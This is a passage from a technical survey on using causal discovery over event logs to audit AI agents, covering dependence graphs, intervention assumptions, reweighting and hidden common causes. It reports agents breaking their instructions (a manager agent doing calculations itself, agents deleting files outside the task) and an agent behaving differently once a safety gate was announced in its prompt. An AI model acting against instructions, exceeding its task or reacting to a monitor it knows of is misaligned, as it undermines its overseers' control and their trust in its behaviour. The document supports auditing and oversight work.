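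| Data | Event types | True arrows | Best F1 | F1 from drawing every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 15 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Simulated | 20 | 17 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Telecom alarms | 24 | 137 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Telecom alarms | 25 | 148 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Two of the older methods in effect drew every possible arrow on the last dataset. Their recall was 1.00 and their precision 0.247, exactly what drawing all 600 possible arrows would give. The best method drew about 307 arrows on that dataset, of which 113 (about 37%) were correct.

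Niagara also does better on simulated data than on real data. It recovered simulated graphs almost perfectly, but Cornanguer and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.35 and 0.36 on these two alarm logs, slightly below the score for drawing every possible arrow. On a third log, they report 0.57. Tian and colleagues also asked three general-purpose language models, from a generation that has since been superseded, for the graph of the 24-type log. The models scored between 0.10 and 0.18.

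It is unclear how much of the gap comes from influences the methods cannot represent, from unrecorded causes, or from coarse timestamps. Simulated data usually follow a model much like the one being fitted, and no real log does. Agent logs are presumably closer to the alarm data than to the simulations in this respect, so we do not expect scores of 0.8 on them.

Knowing from outside the log which connections are possible can make an estimated graph much more accurate. Cüppers and colleagues tested CASCADE on alarms from a simulated network, where the true graph has 147 arrows. When they restricted it to connections that existed in the network, it found 142 of the arrows and no false ones. THP, a method based on Hawkes processes, found 20 under the same restriction. Auditors of agents can often apply a similar restriction. If two agents exchange no messages and share no files or tools, an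 error in one has no obvious way to affect the other, so the auditor can rule out arrows between them in advance.

With 1,000 event types and 50,000 simulated sequences of 64 events, Math reports a precision of 81.5%, a recall of 54.6% and an F1 of 65.4%. A Hawkes method and CASCADE did not finish within three days. Without the allowance for prediction errors, recall rose to 99.7% but precision fell to 4.2%, because tiny errors in the network's probabilities added up over thousands of sequences. Another test was to find which fault codes from real vehicles lead to which failure, with 29,100 event types and 474 kinds of failure. Precision was 68.6% and recall 48.0%, measured against expert annotations that were partly incomplete.

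Computing systems provide another kind of known truth because engineers can break a component on purpose and check whether a method identifies it. *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 735 failure cases from three microservice systems, which are applications made of many small programs that call one another. According to *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), the benchmark covers 11 types of fault and includes 15 methods for comparison. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice System based on Causal Inference* (2024) evaluated nine methods for learning causal graphs and 21 for locating root causes, and concluded that performance still had to improve before the methods could be used effectively in practice. That evaluation used metrics such as processor load rather than event logs. Locating a broken component is also a different task from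 getting every arrow in a graph right, so these results are fairly weak evidence about the accuracy of dependence graphs.

### Causal discovery on an agent's tool calls

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied causal discovery to AI agents. They built a calculator from three agents running on the same Llama model. One agent's job was to break an expression into steps, another's was to calculate, and a manager was supposed to delegate and never use the tools. They ran the calculator 290 times on the same expression, 1 + 2 − 3 * 4/5. The log lists each tool call with its time, the calling agent and the run number.

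They analyzed the log with two algorithms. The first, a heuristics miner, graphs which calls tend to follow which, and how often. The second infers causal links from the times of the calls. It extends LiNGAM, a method that treats each variable as a linear function of its causes plus noise that isn't normally distributed. Under those assumptions, the leftover noise is independent of the supposed cause only if the analyst has the direction right, so the data can reveal the direction. Where a path splits, the causal graph also shows which alternatives the runs took.

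The graphs revealed two unexpected behaviors. In most runs, the manager did calculations itself, against its instructions. The calculator sometimes called a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the input had none, and the logs showed that the model had added them. Both findings are useful to a developer, but counting each agent's calls to each tool would have revealed them without any causal method.

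The links between calls are harder to interpret. One leads from division to addition by either the calculator or the manager. Adding 1 and 2 does not require the result of the division, but the agents' task instructions are to multiply, divide, add and subtract in that order, which is enough to explain why addition comes after division in run after run. If the division tool were unavailable, the agents might well do the addition anyway.

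Fournier and colleagues did not try this, or test any other link between two calls by blocking or adding a call. They did change the specification and rerun the system. Giving the manager an empty list of tools reduced its tool use but did not end it. After they also made the wording of the task and the manager's role stricter, only the calculator used tools. This intervention supports the claim that the specification affects which agent does the calculating, but it does not test the arrows of the causal graph.

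They also calculated how many runs such a graph needs. Only 122 of the 290 runs passed through the split after division, which gave a margin of error of 5.66 percentage points for the share taking each branch. For a 95% chance of seeing a branch taken in 1% of cases, they would have needed more than 298 runs through that split. Harmful actions may occur in far fewer than 1% of cases, which would require more runs.

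### Checks before reporting an arrow

An auditor normally has no true graph to compare the estimated one with, but can still check whether the model fits, whether the same arrows appear when the data change, and how many arrows would be expected by chance.

Time rescaling checks the fit. For each pair of consecutive deletions, the auditor adds up the fitted intensity over the time between them to get the expected number of deletions under the model. In the first example, the rate was 0.11 per hour within ten minutes after an error and 0.01 otherwise. If two deletions are 55 working hours apart and 5 of those hours fall within ten minutes after an error, the expected number is 5 × 0.11 + 50 × 0.01 = 1.05. If the model is right, these expected numbers follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so about 63% of them are below 1 and 5% are above 3. Too many small values mean that deletions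 cluster more than the model predicts, perhaps because it omits a trigger. The auditor should run this check on runs not used for fitting, laid end to end, because a model fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits new data.

Zhang and colleagues judged fit by the likelihood of held-out data, which ranks models but does not show whether even the best one fits adequately. Time rescaling can test whether a model fits adequately, but it can't confirm that the arrows are correct. In the earlier example, the graph estimated from a log without retries gained an arrow from errors to deletions, and a model with that arrow could pass the time-rescaling test.

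To check how stable the graph is, the auditor can draw a random half of the runs, estimate the graph from them, repeat this perhaps a hundred times and report how often each arrow appears. The auditor has to keep each run whole, because events within a run depend on one another. If several runs share a workspace, it is safer to draw whole workspaces. An arrow that appears in 95 of 100 graphs does not depend on a few unusual runs, but it can still be wrong, because a common cause missing from the full log is also missing from every sample.

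The penalty or threshold needs the same treatment. Math found that moving the threshold of one simple association method by 0.02 could lower its F1 by more than 20 points. Published scores can hide this sensitivity. In their simulations, Cüppers and colleagues chose the thresholds for CAUSE and one other method that maximized F1 against the true graph, which an auditor cannot do because the true graph is unknown.

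Testing many possible arrows produces some false ones by chance. A log with 20 event types has 380 possible arrows between different types. If none of them were real, about 19 would still pass a test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to about 0.00013, which keeps the chance of even one false arrow to at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false arrows among those reported. To hold that share to 10%, the auditor sorts the 380 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.1/380, and keeps that arrow and all those before it. The procedure's usual guarantee requires that the tests not depend on one another in certain ways, which is hard to verify in a log. With either correction, the auditor must count every test, including those run with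 other time windows or other definitions of an error.

If a method returns a graph without p-values, the auditor can instead run it on simulated logs in which every event type occurs independently at its observed rate, and count the arrows it returns, all of which are false. When Cüppers and colleagues did this with 20 event types, CASCADE returned no arrows, while THP returned at least one in 45% of cases.

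The first example shows how much the correction matters for rare events. Of its 20 deletions, 11 fell in the periods following an error, which made up a tenth of the time. Chance alone would put about two there. A single planned test at the 5% level would have required five. The Bonferroni correction for 380 arrows raises that to nine, so the 11 still pass. But this calculation treats the 20 deletions as independent. If six of the 11 came from one run that went badly wrong, the log contains much less evidence than 11 independent deletions would provide.

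## Conditions under which a dependence gives the effect of an intervention

An arrow that passes these checks still describes only how an agent behaves when nobody interferes with it. An engineer who plans to repair the delete tool needs to know how the agent will behave after the repair. The engineer can predict this from a log if the repair changes one part of the system and leaves the rest working as before, and if the log contains enough information to separate the effect of errors from the effect of whatever causes them.

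### Two assumptions about an intervention

In *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, Eichler and Didelez (2007) state these requirements for series measured at regular steps. Their system V contains every relevant component, observable or not. For a component a, they add a switch, $\sigma_a(t)$. When the switch is at ∅, the value of a at time t arises naturally. Otherwise someone sets the value, for example to a fixed number x* or by a rule that depends on the past. The switch is a decision and has no probability of its own.

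Write $\bar X_V(t)$ for the history of all components up to and including time t, and ⊥ for "has the same distribution whatever the setting of". The two assumptions are

$$\big(\bar X_V(t-1),\; X_{V\setminus a}(t)\big) \perp \sigma_a(t)$$

$$\{X_V(t+j),\; j \ge 1\} \perp \sigma_a(t) \;\big|\; \bar X_V(t)$$

The first condition is that the decision to intervene carries no information about the past or about the other components at the same moment. This condition fails if engineers install the repaired tool only in workspaces that have already lost files. It also rules out effects within a single step, so the steps have to be short.

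The second assumption is that, given the full history up to time t, including the value of a, the future does not depend on whether that value arose naturally or someone set it. Suppose V contains only errors and deletions. A natural permission error is often a sign that the workspace is badly set up, which makes deletions more likely. An error that an engineer triggers on purpose is not evidence of a bad setup, so the assumption fails. It holds once V also includes the state of the workspace. Eichler and Didelez let V contain components that nobody can observe because the assumptions have to be plausible for the whole system before anyone asks how much of it the log must record.

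### The back-door theorem

Let S be the recorded components, including the cause a and the outcome b. The theorem requires that the recorded history be enough to make the switch irrelevant to b:

$$X_b(t+h) \perp \sigma_a(t) \;\big|\; \bar X_S(t) \quad \text{for every } h \ge 1$$

If so, the expected value of b after someone sets a to x* is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x^*}\big[X_b(t+h)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\varnothing\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_\varnothing\big[X_b(t+h) \,\big|\, X_a(t)=x^*,\ \text{rest of } \bar X_S(t)\big]\Big]$$

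Both expectations on the right concern the undisturbed system, so an auditor can estimate them from a log. The inner expectation forecasts b from the recorded history, with x* in place of the actual value of a. The outer one averages these forecasts over the histories in the log.

To illustrate the averaging with the 1,000 hours from the first example, suppose the log also records whether several users share a workspace, and nothing else affects both errors and deletions. Let a indicate whether a tool has failed in the past ten minutes.

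| Workspace | Recent error | Hours | Deletions | Deletions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | yes | 75 | 9 | 0.12 |
| Shared | no | 75 | 6 | 0.08 |
| Private | yes | 25 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Private | no | 825 | 3 | 0.0036 |

Ignoring the workspaces gives the earlier rates of 0.11 and 0.01 per hour, which suggest that removing errors would cut the 20 deletions to 10. The theorem's estimate is instead the average of the two rates without a recent error, weighted by the share of time the agent spends in each kind of workspace. This is 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.85 × 0.0036, or about 0.015 per hour. Removing errors would therefore leave about 15 deletions, so half of the apparent reduction came from the workspaces.

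An auditor can check the theorem's condition on a dependence graph. An undirected link in the graph joins two components that vary together within a step for reasons the recorded past does not explain. A back-door path from a starts with either an arrow into a or an undirected link. The condition holds if S blocks every back-door path from a that ends with an arrow into b or into anything upstream of b. In the table, the only such path runs from errors back to the workspace and then to deletions, and recording the workspace blocks it.

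Under this rule, some hidden processes do not prevent us from estimating an effect. Eichler and Didelez work through an example that fits the coding agent if we relabel its series. Errors lead to retries, and retries lead to deletions and to further errors. Unrecorded urgency raises retries one step later and deletions two steps later. Suppose one unit of urgency adds one unit to each, one error adds 0.4 retries, and one retry adds 0.5 deletions. A linear forecast of deletions fitted to the recorded series then has the wrong coefficients. The coefficient for retries is 1.0, because a retry is also a sign of urgency, and the coefficient for errors is −0.2, because a retry after an error is a weaker sign. The forecast still gives the correct effect of an error on deletions two steps later, since 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.2, which equals the true 0.4 × 0.5. This effect is correct because every back-door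 path from errors starts through retries, which the log contains. The forecast effect of a retry on deletions is wrong by a factor of two, because urgency lies on an open back-door path between them.

### Missing arrows and missing paths

Under the two assumptions, if the graph of the whole system has no arrow from a to b, setting a at time t has no effect on b at time t + 1. If the graph has no directed path from a to b, setting a has no effect on b at any later time. In the graph E → R → D, triggering an error cannot change deletions at the next step, but it can change them later. No path leads back from D, so preventing a deletion would not change later errors or retries.

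Eichler and Didelez describe the arrows present in the graph as only potentially causal. They add that Granger did not ask whether anyone could intervene on *a*. Engineers can block a retry, but it is less clear what it would mean to set the event "agent misreads the task" and leave everything else unchanged.

The same interpretation applies to events at irregular times. According to *Model-free Methods for Event History Analysis and Efficient Adjustment (PhD Thesis)* (2025), a test of local independence is a test of no direct causal effect if the log covers the whole causal system.

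### Changing one intensity and leaving the others alone

*Graphical Criteria for the Identification of Marginal Causal Effects* (Røysland, Ryalen and colleagues, 2022) defines causal validity, the continuous-time version of these assumptions. The likelihood of a log, introduced earlier for fitting Hawkes models, is a product with one factor for each event type. The factor for type i contains only that type's intensity, $\lambda_i$, and the times of its events.

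A model is causally valid for an intervention on type i if replacing the intensity $\lambda_i$ with $\tilde\lambda_i$, while keeping every other factor, gives the distribution of events that the changed system would produce. Suppose an engineer halves the rate of retries. Deletions may well become rarer, because fewer retries precede them. Validity requires that, after any given history, the agent still delete files at the same rate as before. Knudsen, Rytgaard and Martinussen (2026), in *Causal invariance and identifiability for interventions in multi-state models*, call this property causal invariance. They stress that it is plausible only for the full system, including its unrecorded parts. Assuming it for the recorded part alone would "conflate association with causation".

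Eliminability determines which processes may go unrecorded without destroying validity. An auditor can ignore a hidden process if at least one of two things is true, given the recorded history:

- the event type under intervention is locally independent of the hidden process, or
- all the other recorded types are locally independent of it.

If several processes are hidden, the auditor removes them one at a time, and each check treats the hidden processes that remain as known. The new intensity must also depend only on recorded events.

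In Røysland and colleagues' example of a drug and a heart condition, a study can ignore a pharmacy shortage that affects only when treatment starts, and a change of job that affects the heart but not the treatment. Similarly, when the intervention is on the coding agent's retries, a hidden process is harmless if it only makes retries more likely or only makes deletions more likely. Urgency affects both retries and deletions, so it is not eliminable for an intervention on retries. It is eliminable for an intervention on errors, as long as urgent tasks do not themselves produce more errors. The same log can therefore support a claim about preventing errors but not the matching claim about preventing retries.

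Knudsen and colleagues show that the conditions also depend on whether the intervention changes when something happens or which of several things happens. They consider patients with incurable esophageal cancer who need a procedure to help them swallow. One policy would always choose a stent, without changing when patients have the procedure. An unmeasured factor can then influence both the choice of procedure and how soon a patient needs one, because the need comes before the choice, but it must not influence both the choice and later survival. A similar policy for an agent might turn every retry into a dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it. But agents often retry more than once, and the timing of the second retry is determined after the choice at the first, so an unmeasured factor that influences both can bias the analysis.

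The data don't show whether these conditions hold. Røysland (2012), in *Counterfactual Analyses with Graphical Models Based on Local Independence*, writes that whether a calculated distribution would govern the changed system is "generally not testable" and depends mostly on whether the analyst has measured every common cause. An auditor has to use knowledge of how the agent works to argue that the distribution would apply.

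### Reweighting the log

If validity holds and the hidden processes are eliminable, the auditor can make the recorded runs stand in for runs of the changed system by giving each run a weight. The weight is the probability of the run after the intervention divided by its probability before. All factors of the likelihood cancel except the one for the event type under intervention. With ρ for the ratio of the new intensity to the old, this leaves

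$$W = \prod_{s \,\in\, \text{retries}} \rho(s)\;\exp\!\left(\int_0^T \big(1-\rho(t)\big)\,\lambda_R(t)\,dt\right)$$

The expected value of any outcome in the changed system is then the average of W times that outcome over the recorded runs. The auditor needs a good model of when the agent retries, but no model of deletions.

Suppose an intervention halves the retry rate, so that ρ = 1/2 throughout. A run has 3 retries, and its retry intensity adds up to 2, which is the expected number of retries under the model given what happened. The product is (1/2)³ = 1/8. The exponent is half of 2, or 1, so the second factor is e. The weight is therefore (1/8)e, or about 0.34, and this run counts about a third as much as a run with weight 1. A run with the same accumulated intensity and no retries would get a weight of e, or about 2.72.

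If every run had an accumulated intensity of 2, and retries did not influence one another, the weights would change the mix of runs as follows.

| Retries in the run | Weight | Share of runs in the log | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 14% | 37% |
| 1 | 1.36 | 27% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 27% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 18% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.17 | 9% | 2% |

The average number of retries per run falls from 2 to 1, as it should. If runs in the log have 0.2 deletions per retry on average, the weighted average number of deletions per run falls from 0.4 to 0.2. In a real log, the accumulated intensity differs from run to run, and the weights account for this difference.

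Røysland and colleagues applied such weights to Norwegian records of cervical screening. Doctors later found more precancerous changes in women who had tested negative with one brand of HPV test than in women who had tested negative with two other brands. But women tested with that brand also had more follow-up testing, which by itself detects more disease. The weights simulate equally frequent follow-up testing for all brands. Agent logs can have the same problem if a company inspects some agents more often than others.

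### Overlap

Overlap requires that anything that can happen after the intervention could also have happened in the logged system. Halving the retry rate meets this condition, but making a tool ask for approval fails it if no tool has ever done so. The log then has no record of how the agent responds to such a request, and no weighting of the logged data can recover that behavior.

Even when overlap holds in principle, there may be too few observations to use. In the table of workspaces, private ones had a recent error for only 25 of their 850 hours, and those 25 hours included two deletions. An estimate of what would happen if errors became common everywhere would depend mostly on those two deletions. The estimate for removing errors is better supported because it uses 900 hours without a recent error.

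Long runs also make reweighting less precise, because the weights multiply over time. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision. For the halved retry rate with an accumulated intensity of 2, it is 61% of the actual number. At an accumulated intensity of 20, 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 7. A ban on retries is harder still to evaluate, since only runs without any retry keep a positive weight. At an accumulated intensity of 8, only about one run in 3,000 has no retries. Røysland notes that analysts have sometimes found reweighting too unstable to use, and his conditions for it to work limit how far the new intensity can differ from the old.

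Wald, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Time After Time*, train a model to predict the outcome from the history, without using weights. For each recorded run, they simulate when the new policy would have acted, find the first moment when the simulation differs from the record, and use the model's own prediction from that moment as the training target. They prove that the method evaluates the new policy correctly, but only under causal validity and overlap. The method makes better use of existing overlap but can't make up for overlap missing from the data.

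Another response is to shorten the history. *Causal Inference for Event Pairs in Multivariate Point Processes* (Gao, Subramanian and colleagues) uses only whether each event type occurred within a recent window, partly because matching long histories could require unlimited data. Overlap then means that, for every combination of other recent events, the event under study has a chance strictly between 0 and 1 of having occurred in the window. This assumes that nothing before the window matters, nor how often or exactly when an event occurred within it. That seems doubtful for a language-model agent, because an instruction from the first minute of a run can remain in its input for hours.

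### Where exact cancellation matters

Only some of these steps require faithfulness, the assumption that influences never cancel exactly. Røysland and colleagues do not assume it in their results on eliminability and weighting. Those results start from a graph that the analyst already accepts, and they rely only on the fact that separation in the graph implies independence in the data. An auditor who draws the graph from the agent's design, and can use that design to justify each missing arrow, does not need faithfulness either.

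An auditor who learns the graph from the log has to assume that independence in the data means a missing arrow. Røysland and colleagues construct an example in which this assumption fails. A hidden factor raises the rates of two events, and the first event also changes the rate of the second by just enough to make the second locally independent of the first in the log. With one choice of their parameters, the second event's intensity at time 1 is 1.12 whether or not the first event has happened. If someone prevents the first event, however, the intensity rises to 1.27. The learned graph has no arrow from the first event to the second, so a causal reading of it would wrongly predict no change.

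They describe the example as somewhat extreme, and influences that arise independently should rarely cancel so neatly. But engineers can produce near-cancellation on purpose. Suppose a company finds that errors lead to deletions, so it makes its agent ask the user for permission after an error and adjusts the rule until deletions are no more frequent after errors than at other times. A graph learned from the new log may show no dependence between errors and deletions, although errors still push the agent toward deletion and only the safeguard offsets this effect. If someone then removes the safeguard as unnecessary, deletions after errors will rise.

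### When the log holds the model's entire input

Language-model agents offer an argument that patients and economies do not. A language model produces each output from its input, its weights, its settings and some random sampling:

$$Y_t = f(x_t,\; w,\; c,\; \varepsilon_t)$$

Here x is the complete text the model receives, w the weights, c the settings and ε the sampling noise. Urgency, a user's mood or a badly set-up workspace can affect the output only by changing this text. If the log contains the entire text, it seems no common cause of input and output can be hidden.

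If the weights and settings stay fixed and the noise is unrelated to the task, the model's response at a single step to an input containing an error message has the same distribution whether the error arose naturally or an engineer typed it in. Eichler and Didelez's second assumption then holds for the next output by construction. In medicine, researchers usually have to argue for this assumption from background knowledge.

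The argument also helps over longer stretches when the intervention is on something the model decides, such as whether to retry. Given a complete record of inputs, retries are locally independent of every hidden process outside the model, so all such processes are eliminable. Tool errors are different because the environment produces them. A badly set-up workspace makes commands fail and also determines what later commands return, so it is a common cause of errors and of the agent's later inputs even when the log records everything the model reads.

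The argument fails if the record is incomplete, and gaps are easy to overlook. The log may omit the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a company places before the conversation. An agent may also have a memory, which is text that it saves in one run and reads in another. If it once noted that lock files in a certain workspace are safe to remove, the note may lead to a deletion months later, in a workspace whose faults also cause errors. Some services route each request to one of several models. If heavy traffic makes tools time out and also sends requests to a cheaper model that makes more careless deletions, errors and deletions will rise together, and the log will not show why unless it records which model answered.

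The settings include more than a temperature and a model name. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, reran an agent on logged inputs with the same model and random seeds, and all 99 logged runs were identical. On a separate set of 40 test inputs, outputs were repeatable within one server process, but 14 of the 40 differed between processes. With a different version of the low-level computing code, only 2 of the 99 runs came out the same. These differences matter most to someone trying to reproduce one exact run. If they are unrelated to the task, they act like extra sampling noise and need not bias an estimated rate.

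A complete record still doesn't give an auditor enough to estimate from. The guarantee concerns the model's response to one exact input, and an input of several thousand words will almost never occur twice. For the input that preceded the deletion, the log contains one response. It contains no case in which the model received the same text without the error message. This is a failure of overlap in its most extreme form. (Runs that start from identical text are an exception, like the 290 runs of the calculator agents, but they usually diverge after a few steps.)

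The auditor can replace the full input with a summary, such as whether an error occurred in the past ten minutes. This makes many runs comparable, but the guarantee no longer applies because it holds only for the full text. If the summary omits the urgent tone of a user's message, for example, that tone confounds the estimate just as if the log had never recorded it. A neural network that reads the full text removes the need to choose a summary by hand, but its predictions for inputs the agent never received are based on the agent's responses to similar ones. Editing a complete input and running the model again is more reliable, and a later section covers this method.

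### Announcing a safety gate

Agents can also break invariance by reading about the intervention, which most recorded systems cannot do. Zhao and colleagues tested this with an agent that ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a second model scored the risk of each command. They wanted to use logs to predict the effect of adding a gate that ends a run as soon as a score exceeds a threshold. A logged run should look the same as a run with the gate up to the first score above the threshold, so one can apply the threshold to old logs and count the runs the gate would have ended.

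This calculation needs two assumptions. The first is invariance, meaning that the model, tools and users stay as they were. The second, which Zhao and colleagues call no anticipation, is that nothing the agent reads reveals the change. They ran each of 400 combinations of task and random seed three times, once without a gate, once with a gate the agent did not know about, and once with a gate that its prompt announced. The unannounced gate ended 153 of the 400 runs, in line with the prediction from logs. The announced gate ended 181, which was 29 more than predicted, a difference of 7.25 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.2).

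In each of the three conditions, 10 of the 400 runs included a harmful action, so the extra stops did not coincide with fewer harmful runs. The experiment does not show why the agent behaved differently. It may have responded to the meaning of the announcement, or any extra text in the prompt might have had a similar effect. This matters little for forecasting, because either way the rate of high-scoring commands changed when the gate was not supposed to affect it.

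Many corrective actions give the agent new text to read, such as a warning in the system prompt or a more informative error message. Their effect depends partly on how the agent responds to the wording, and logs from before the change contain no examples of that response. The effect of a repair that only stops the delete tool from failing is easier to predict from logs, because the agent has seen successful deletions before and nothing it reads mentions the repair.

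## Hidden common causes

We could reason easily about urgent tasks and badly set-up workspaces in the earlier examples because we knew they were there. An auditor usually does not know whether such causes are present. An unrecorded process can create an arrow between two recorded event types, with a plausible delay and a clear direction, and the log may show nothing unusual.

### An unlogged wake-up

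Suppose a scheduler wakes an agent at random times, once an hour on average, and the log does not record the wake-ups. Each wake-up has a 0.6 probability of triggering a tool error (E) within a minute, perhaps because the agent's access has expired. Independently, it has a 0.3 probability of triggering a deletion outside the task (D) 5 to 15 minutes after the wake-up. Nothing else triggers either event.

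In 1,000 hours we should expect 1,000 wake-ups, 600 errors and 300 deletions. Consider the period from 5 to 15 minutes after an error. The wake-up behind the error leads to a deletion with probability 0.3. Other wake-ups add deletions at the usual 0.3 per hour, or 0.05 in ten minutes. If we ignore the short delay between wake-up and error, the chance of at least one deletion in this window is

$$1 - 0.7 \times e^{-0.05} \approx 0.33$$

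The chance of a deletion in a ten-minute window chosen at random is about 0.05. Deletions are therefore almost seven times as likely in the window after an error, although errors have no effect on them.

A Hawkes model describes this log well. With enough data, it would estimate that each error triggers 0.3 deletions and that the base rate is 0.12 deletions per hour, which comes from the wake-ups that cause no error. These estimates give the correct total of 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.3 deletions per hour. But an auditor who interprets the model causally would predict that blocking all errors cuts the deletions from 300 to 120, when there would still be 300.

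The direction of the dependence is also misleading. Errors help predict deletions, but not the reverse, because any error from the same wake-up happened at least four minutes before the deletion. This asymmetry comes only from the two delays, but the auditor might take it as a sign that errors cause deletions.

If the log recorded wake-ups, the mistake would be easy to find. About 180 of the 600 wake-ups with an error lead to a deletion, as do about 120 of the 400 without one. The share is 30% in both groups.

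### Schedulers, operators, load and model updates

Hidden common causes also affect the behavior of real agents, often several at once. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. A scheduler prompted each agent every 20 minutes for a week. When a session ran into server limits or the platform's rate limits, the researchers restarted it by hand, occasionally at a higher or lower frequency. The timing of an agent's actions therefore depended on the scheduler, server load and the researchers' manual restarts. A log of only posts and errors would show the effects of all three without identifying the causes.

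Heavy load can make tools time out for many agents at once, so their errors will coincide even if the agents never exchange a message. A human operator can also be a common cause. Someone working with an agent may interrupt its commands and also give it riskier tasks, so interruptions and risky tasks will both cluster during office hours.

Unrecorded model updates usually act more slowly. Suppose an update halfway through a log raises errors from 0.5 to 1.5 per hour and deletions from 0.01 to 0.05 per hour, but errors and deletions remain unrelated within each half. Three quarters of the errors fall in the second half, so the average deletion rate just after an error is 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.04 per hour, compared with 0.03 overall.

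Unlike in the wake-up case, the deletion rate is just as high shortly before an error as after it, and the dependence disappears if the auditor analyzes each half separately. Comparing only events from the same agent on the same day removes most of the influence of slow hidden causes, even ones nobody has identified. It does not control for wake-ups or load spikes that act within minutes.

Companies can also prevent part of the problem by logging more. The model name in the SAP log shown earlier includes a date. A general name that the provider can point at a newer model would hide the update. The log should also identify the version of the agent's instructions, because the company can rewrite them without changing the model name.

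### Graphs for partly recorded systems

Mogensen and Hansen developed directed mixed graphs for systems in which some processes are unrecorded. These graphs contain ordinary arrows and two-headed links. The link E ↔ D represents an unrecorded common cause of E and D. It differs from the pair of arrows E → D and D → E, and two event types can have all three at once.

If we know the graph of the full system, we can work out the mixed graph of its recorded part. *Weak equivalence of local independence graphs* (Mogensen, 2023) does this for alarms in an industrial plant with 12 processes, two of them unrecorded. The path 5 → 9 → 6 runs through the unrecorded process 9, so it becomes the arrow 5 → 6. Process 9 affects both 6 and 12, which gives the link 6 ↔ 12. An arrow in a mixed graph can therefore stand for a chain with unrecorded steps.

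The rule for reading independence off such a graph is μ-separation (mu-separation), which extends δ-separation to two-headed links. It uses walks, which may pass through the same node more than once. Let C be the set of event types whose histories the auditor keeps. A walk from E to D is connecting if it meets four conditions:

- E is not in C.
- The last link has an arrowhead at D.
- Every collider on the walk is in C or has a directed path into C.
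- No other node between the two ends is in C.

If no walk is connecting, D is μ-separated from E given C, which under mild conditions implies that D is locally independent of E given C. The link E ↔ D has an arrowhead at each end, so it allows errors to predict deletions and vice versa.

Different mixed graphs can imply the same independences, and an analyst then cannot distinguish them by testing those independences, however much data is available. Mogensen and Hansen proved that each such equivalence class has a largest graph, which contains every link that appears in any member. An analyst can construct this graph from the independences alone. In a drawing of it, a solid link is in every equivalent graph, a dashed link is in only some of them, and a missing link is in none.

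Suppose the log contains only errors and deletions, and each helps to predict the other. Two arrows, one in each direction, would explain this, but so would a single two-headed link, which represents a hidden common cause. Every link between errors and deletions is therefore dashed, and we cannot tell from the log whether errors affect deletions at all.

A third event type can resolve this. Suppose the log also records file server outages, which make commands fail and do not depend on the agent's actions. If errors (E) lead to deletions (D), outages should help to predict deletions when the auditor leaves errors out of the analysis. If E and D share only a hidden cause, outages will help only when the auditor includes errors, because E is a collider on the walk outages → E ↔ D. When this second pattern appears, every equivalent graph has the link E ↔ D, and none has an arrow from E to D.

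These conclusions require faithfulness, which the wake-up example violates. Its mixed graph contains E ↔ D, so deletions should predict errors, but the delays prevent that. A method that assumes faithfulness would rule out the two-headed link and wrongly return a solid arrow from E to D. A record of outages would reveal the mistake, because the extra errors during outages would not be followed by extra deletions.

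Mogensen proved that deciding whether two mixed graphs are equivalent is coNP-complete, even when the graphs have few links, so probably no algorithm is fast for all large graphs. He proposes weaker forms of equivalence that distinguish fewer graphs but take less computation. If a regularity condition holds, each class of weakly equivalent graphs still has a largest graph.

Local independence is also difficult to test for quantities that vary continuously, such as server load. In *Markov-Equivalent Conditional Independence Graphs on Path Spaces*, Kempf, Kilbertus and Manten (2026) write that no general tests exist for broad classes of such processes. They instead divide each record into a past and a future segment and test independence between segments. Their criterion allows for hidden causes and loops, and each of its equivalence classes also has a largest graph.

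### A rank test for hidden processes

Jin and Huang (2025), in *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks*, try to find the hidden processes themselves. They divide time into short bins and count the events of each type. As the bins get shorter, a Hawkes process approaches a linear model of these counts:

$$N_i^{(n)} = \theta_i + \sum_j \sum_{k \ge 1} \theta_{ij}^{(k)}\, N_j^{(n-k)} + \varepsilon_i^{(n)}$$

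Here $N_i^{(n)}$ is the number of type i events in bin n, and $\theta_i$ is the base rate times the bin width. The coefficient $\theta_{ij}^{(k)}$ is the area under the kernel from j to i over the k-th bin of delay, and ε is noise uncorrelated over time.

The test also assumes that all kernels have the same shape and differ only in size. Suppose a hidden process drives both errors and deletions, and neither depends on its own past. The expected count of errors is then a constant plus a multiple of one weighted sum of recent hidden events. The expected count of deletions is a constant plus a different multiple of the same sum. Any covariance they have with other event types must come through that sum, so their covariances are proportional:

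| | Covariance with timeouts | Covariance with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Deletions | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In this invented example, the first row is three times the second, so the matrix has rank 1. If separate hidden processes caused the errors and the deletions, the rows would generally not be proportional and the rank would be 2. When errors and deletions also depend on their own past, Jin and Huang add the counts of both from the last m bins to the matrix. A hidden common cause then gives a rank of 2m + 1.

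They prove that the method can recover the graph, including hidden common causes, under several conditions. Each hidden process must affect at least two recorded event types, called its observed surrogates, without acting through another recorded type. The paths to these surrogates must have the same number of hidden steps and no loops. The algorithm leaves out any hidden process that does not meet the path condition. The wake-up fails the requirement on kernel shape, because it triggers errors within a minute but deletions only after five. A log with only errors and deletions would also lack the third event type needed for the covariances.

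In simulations with 80,000 bins, the method was accurate when the bins were short. The table gives F1 scores for three small graphs, with bin width as a fraction of the average delay between cause and effect.

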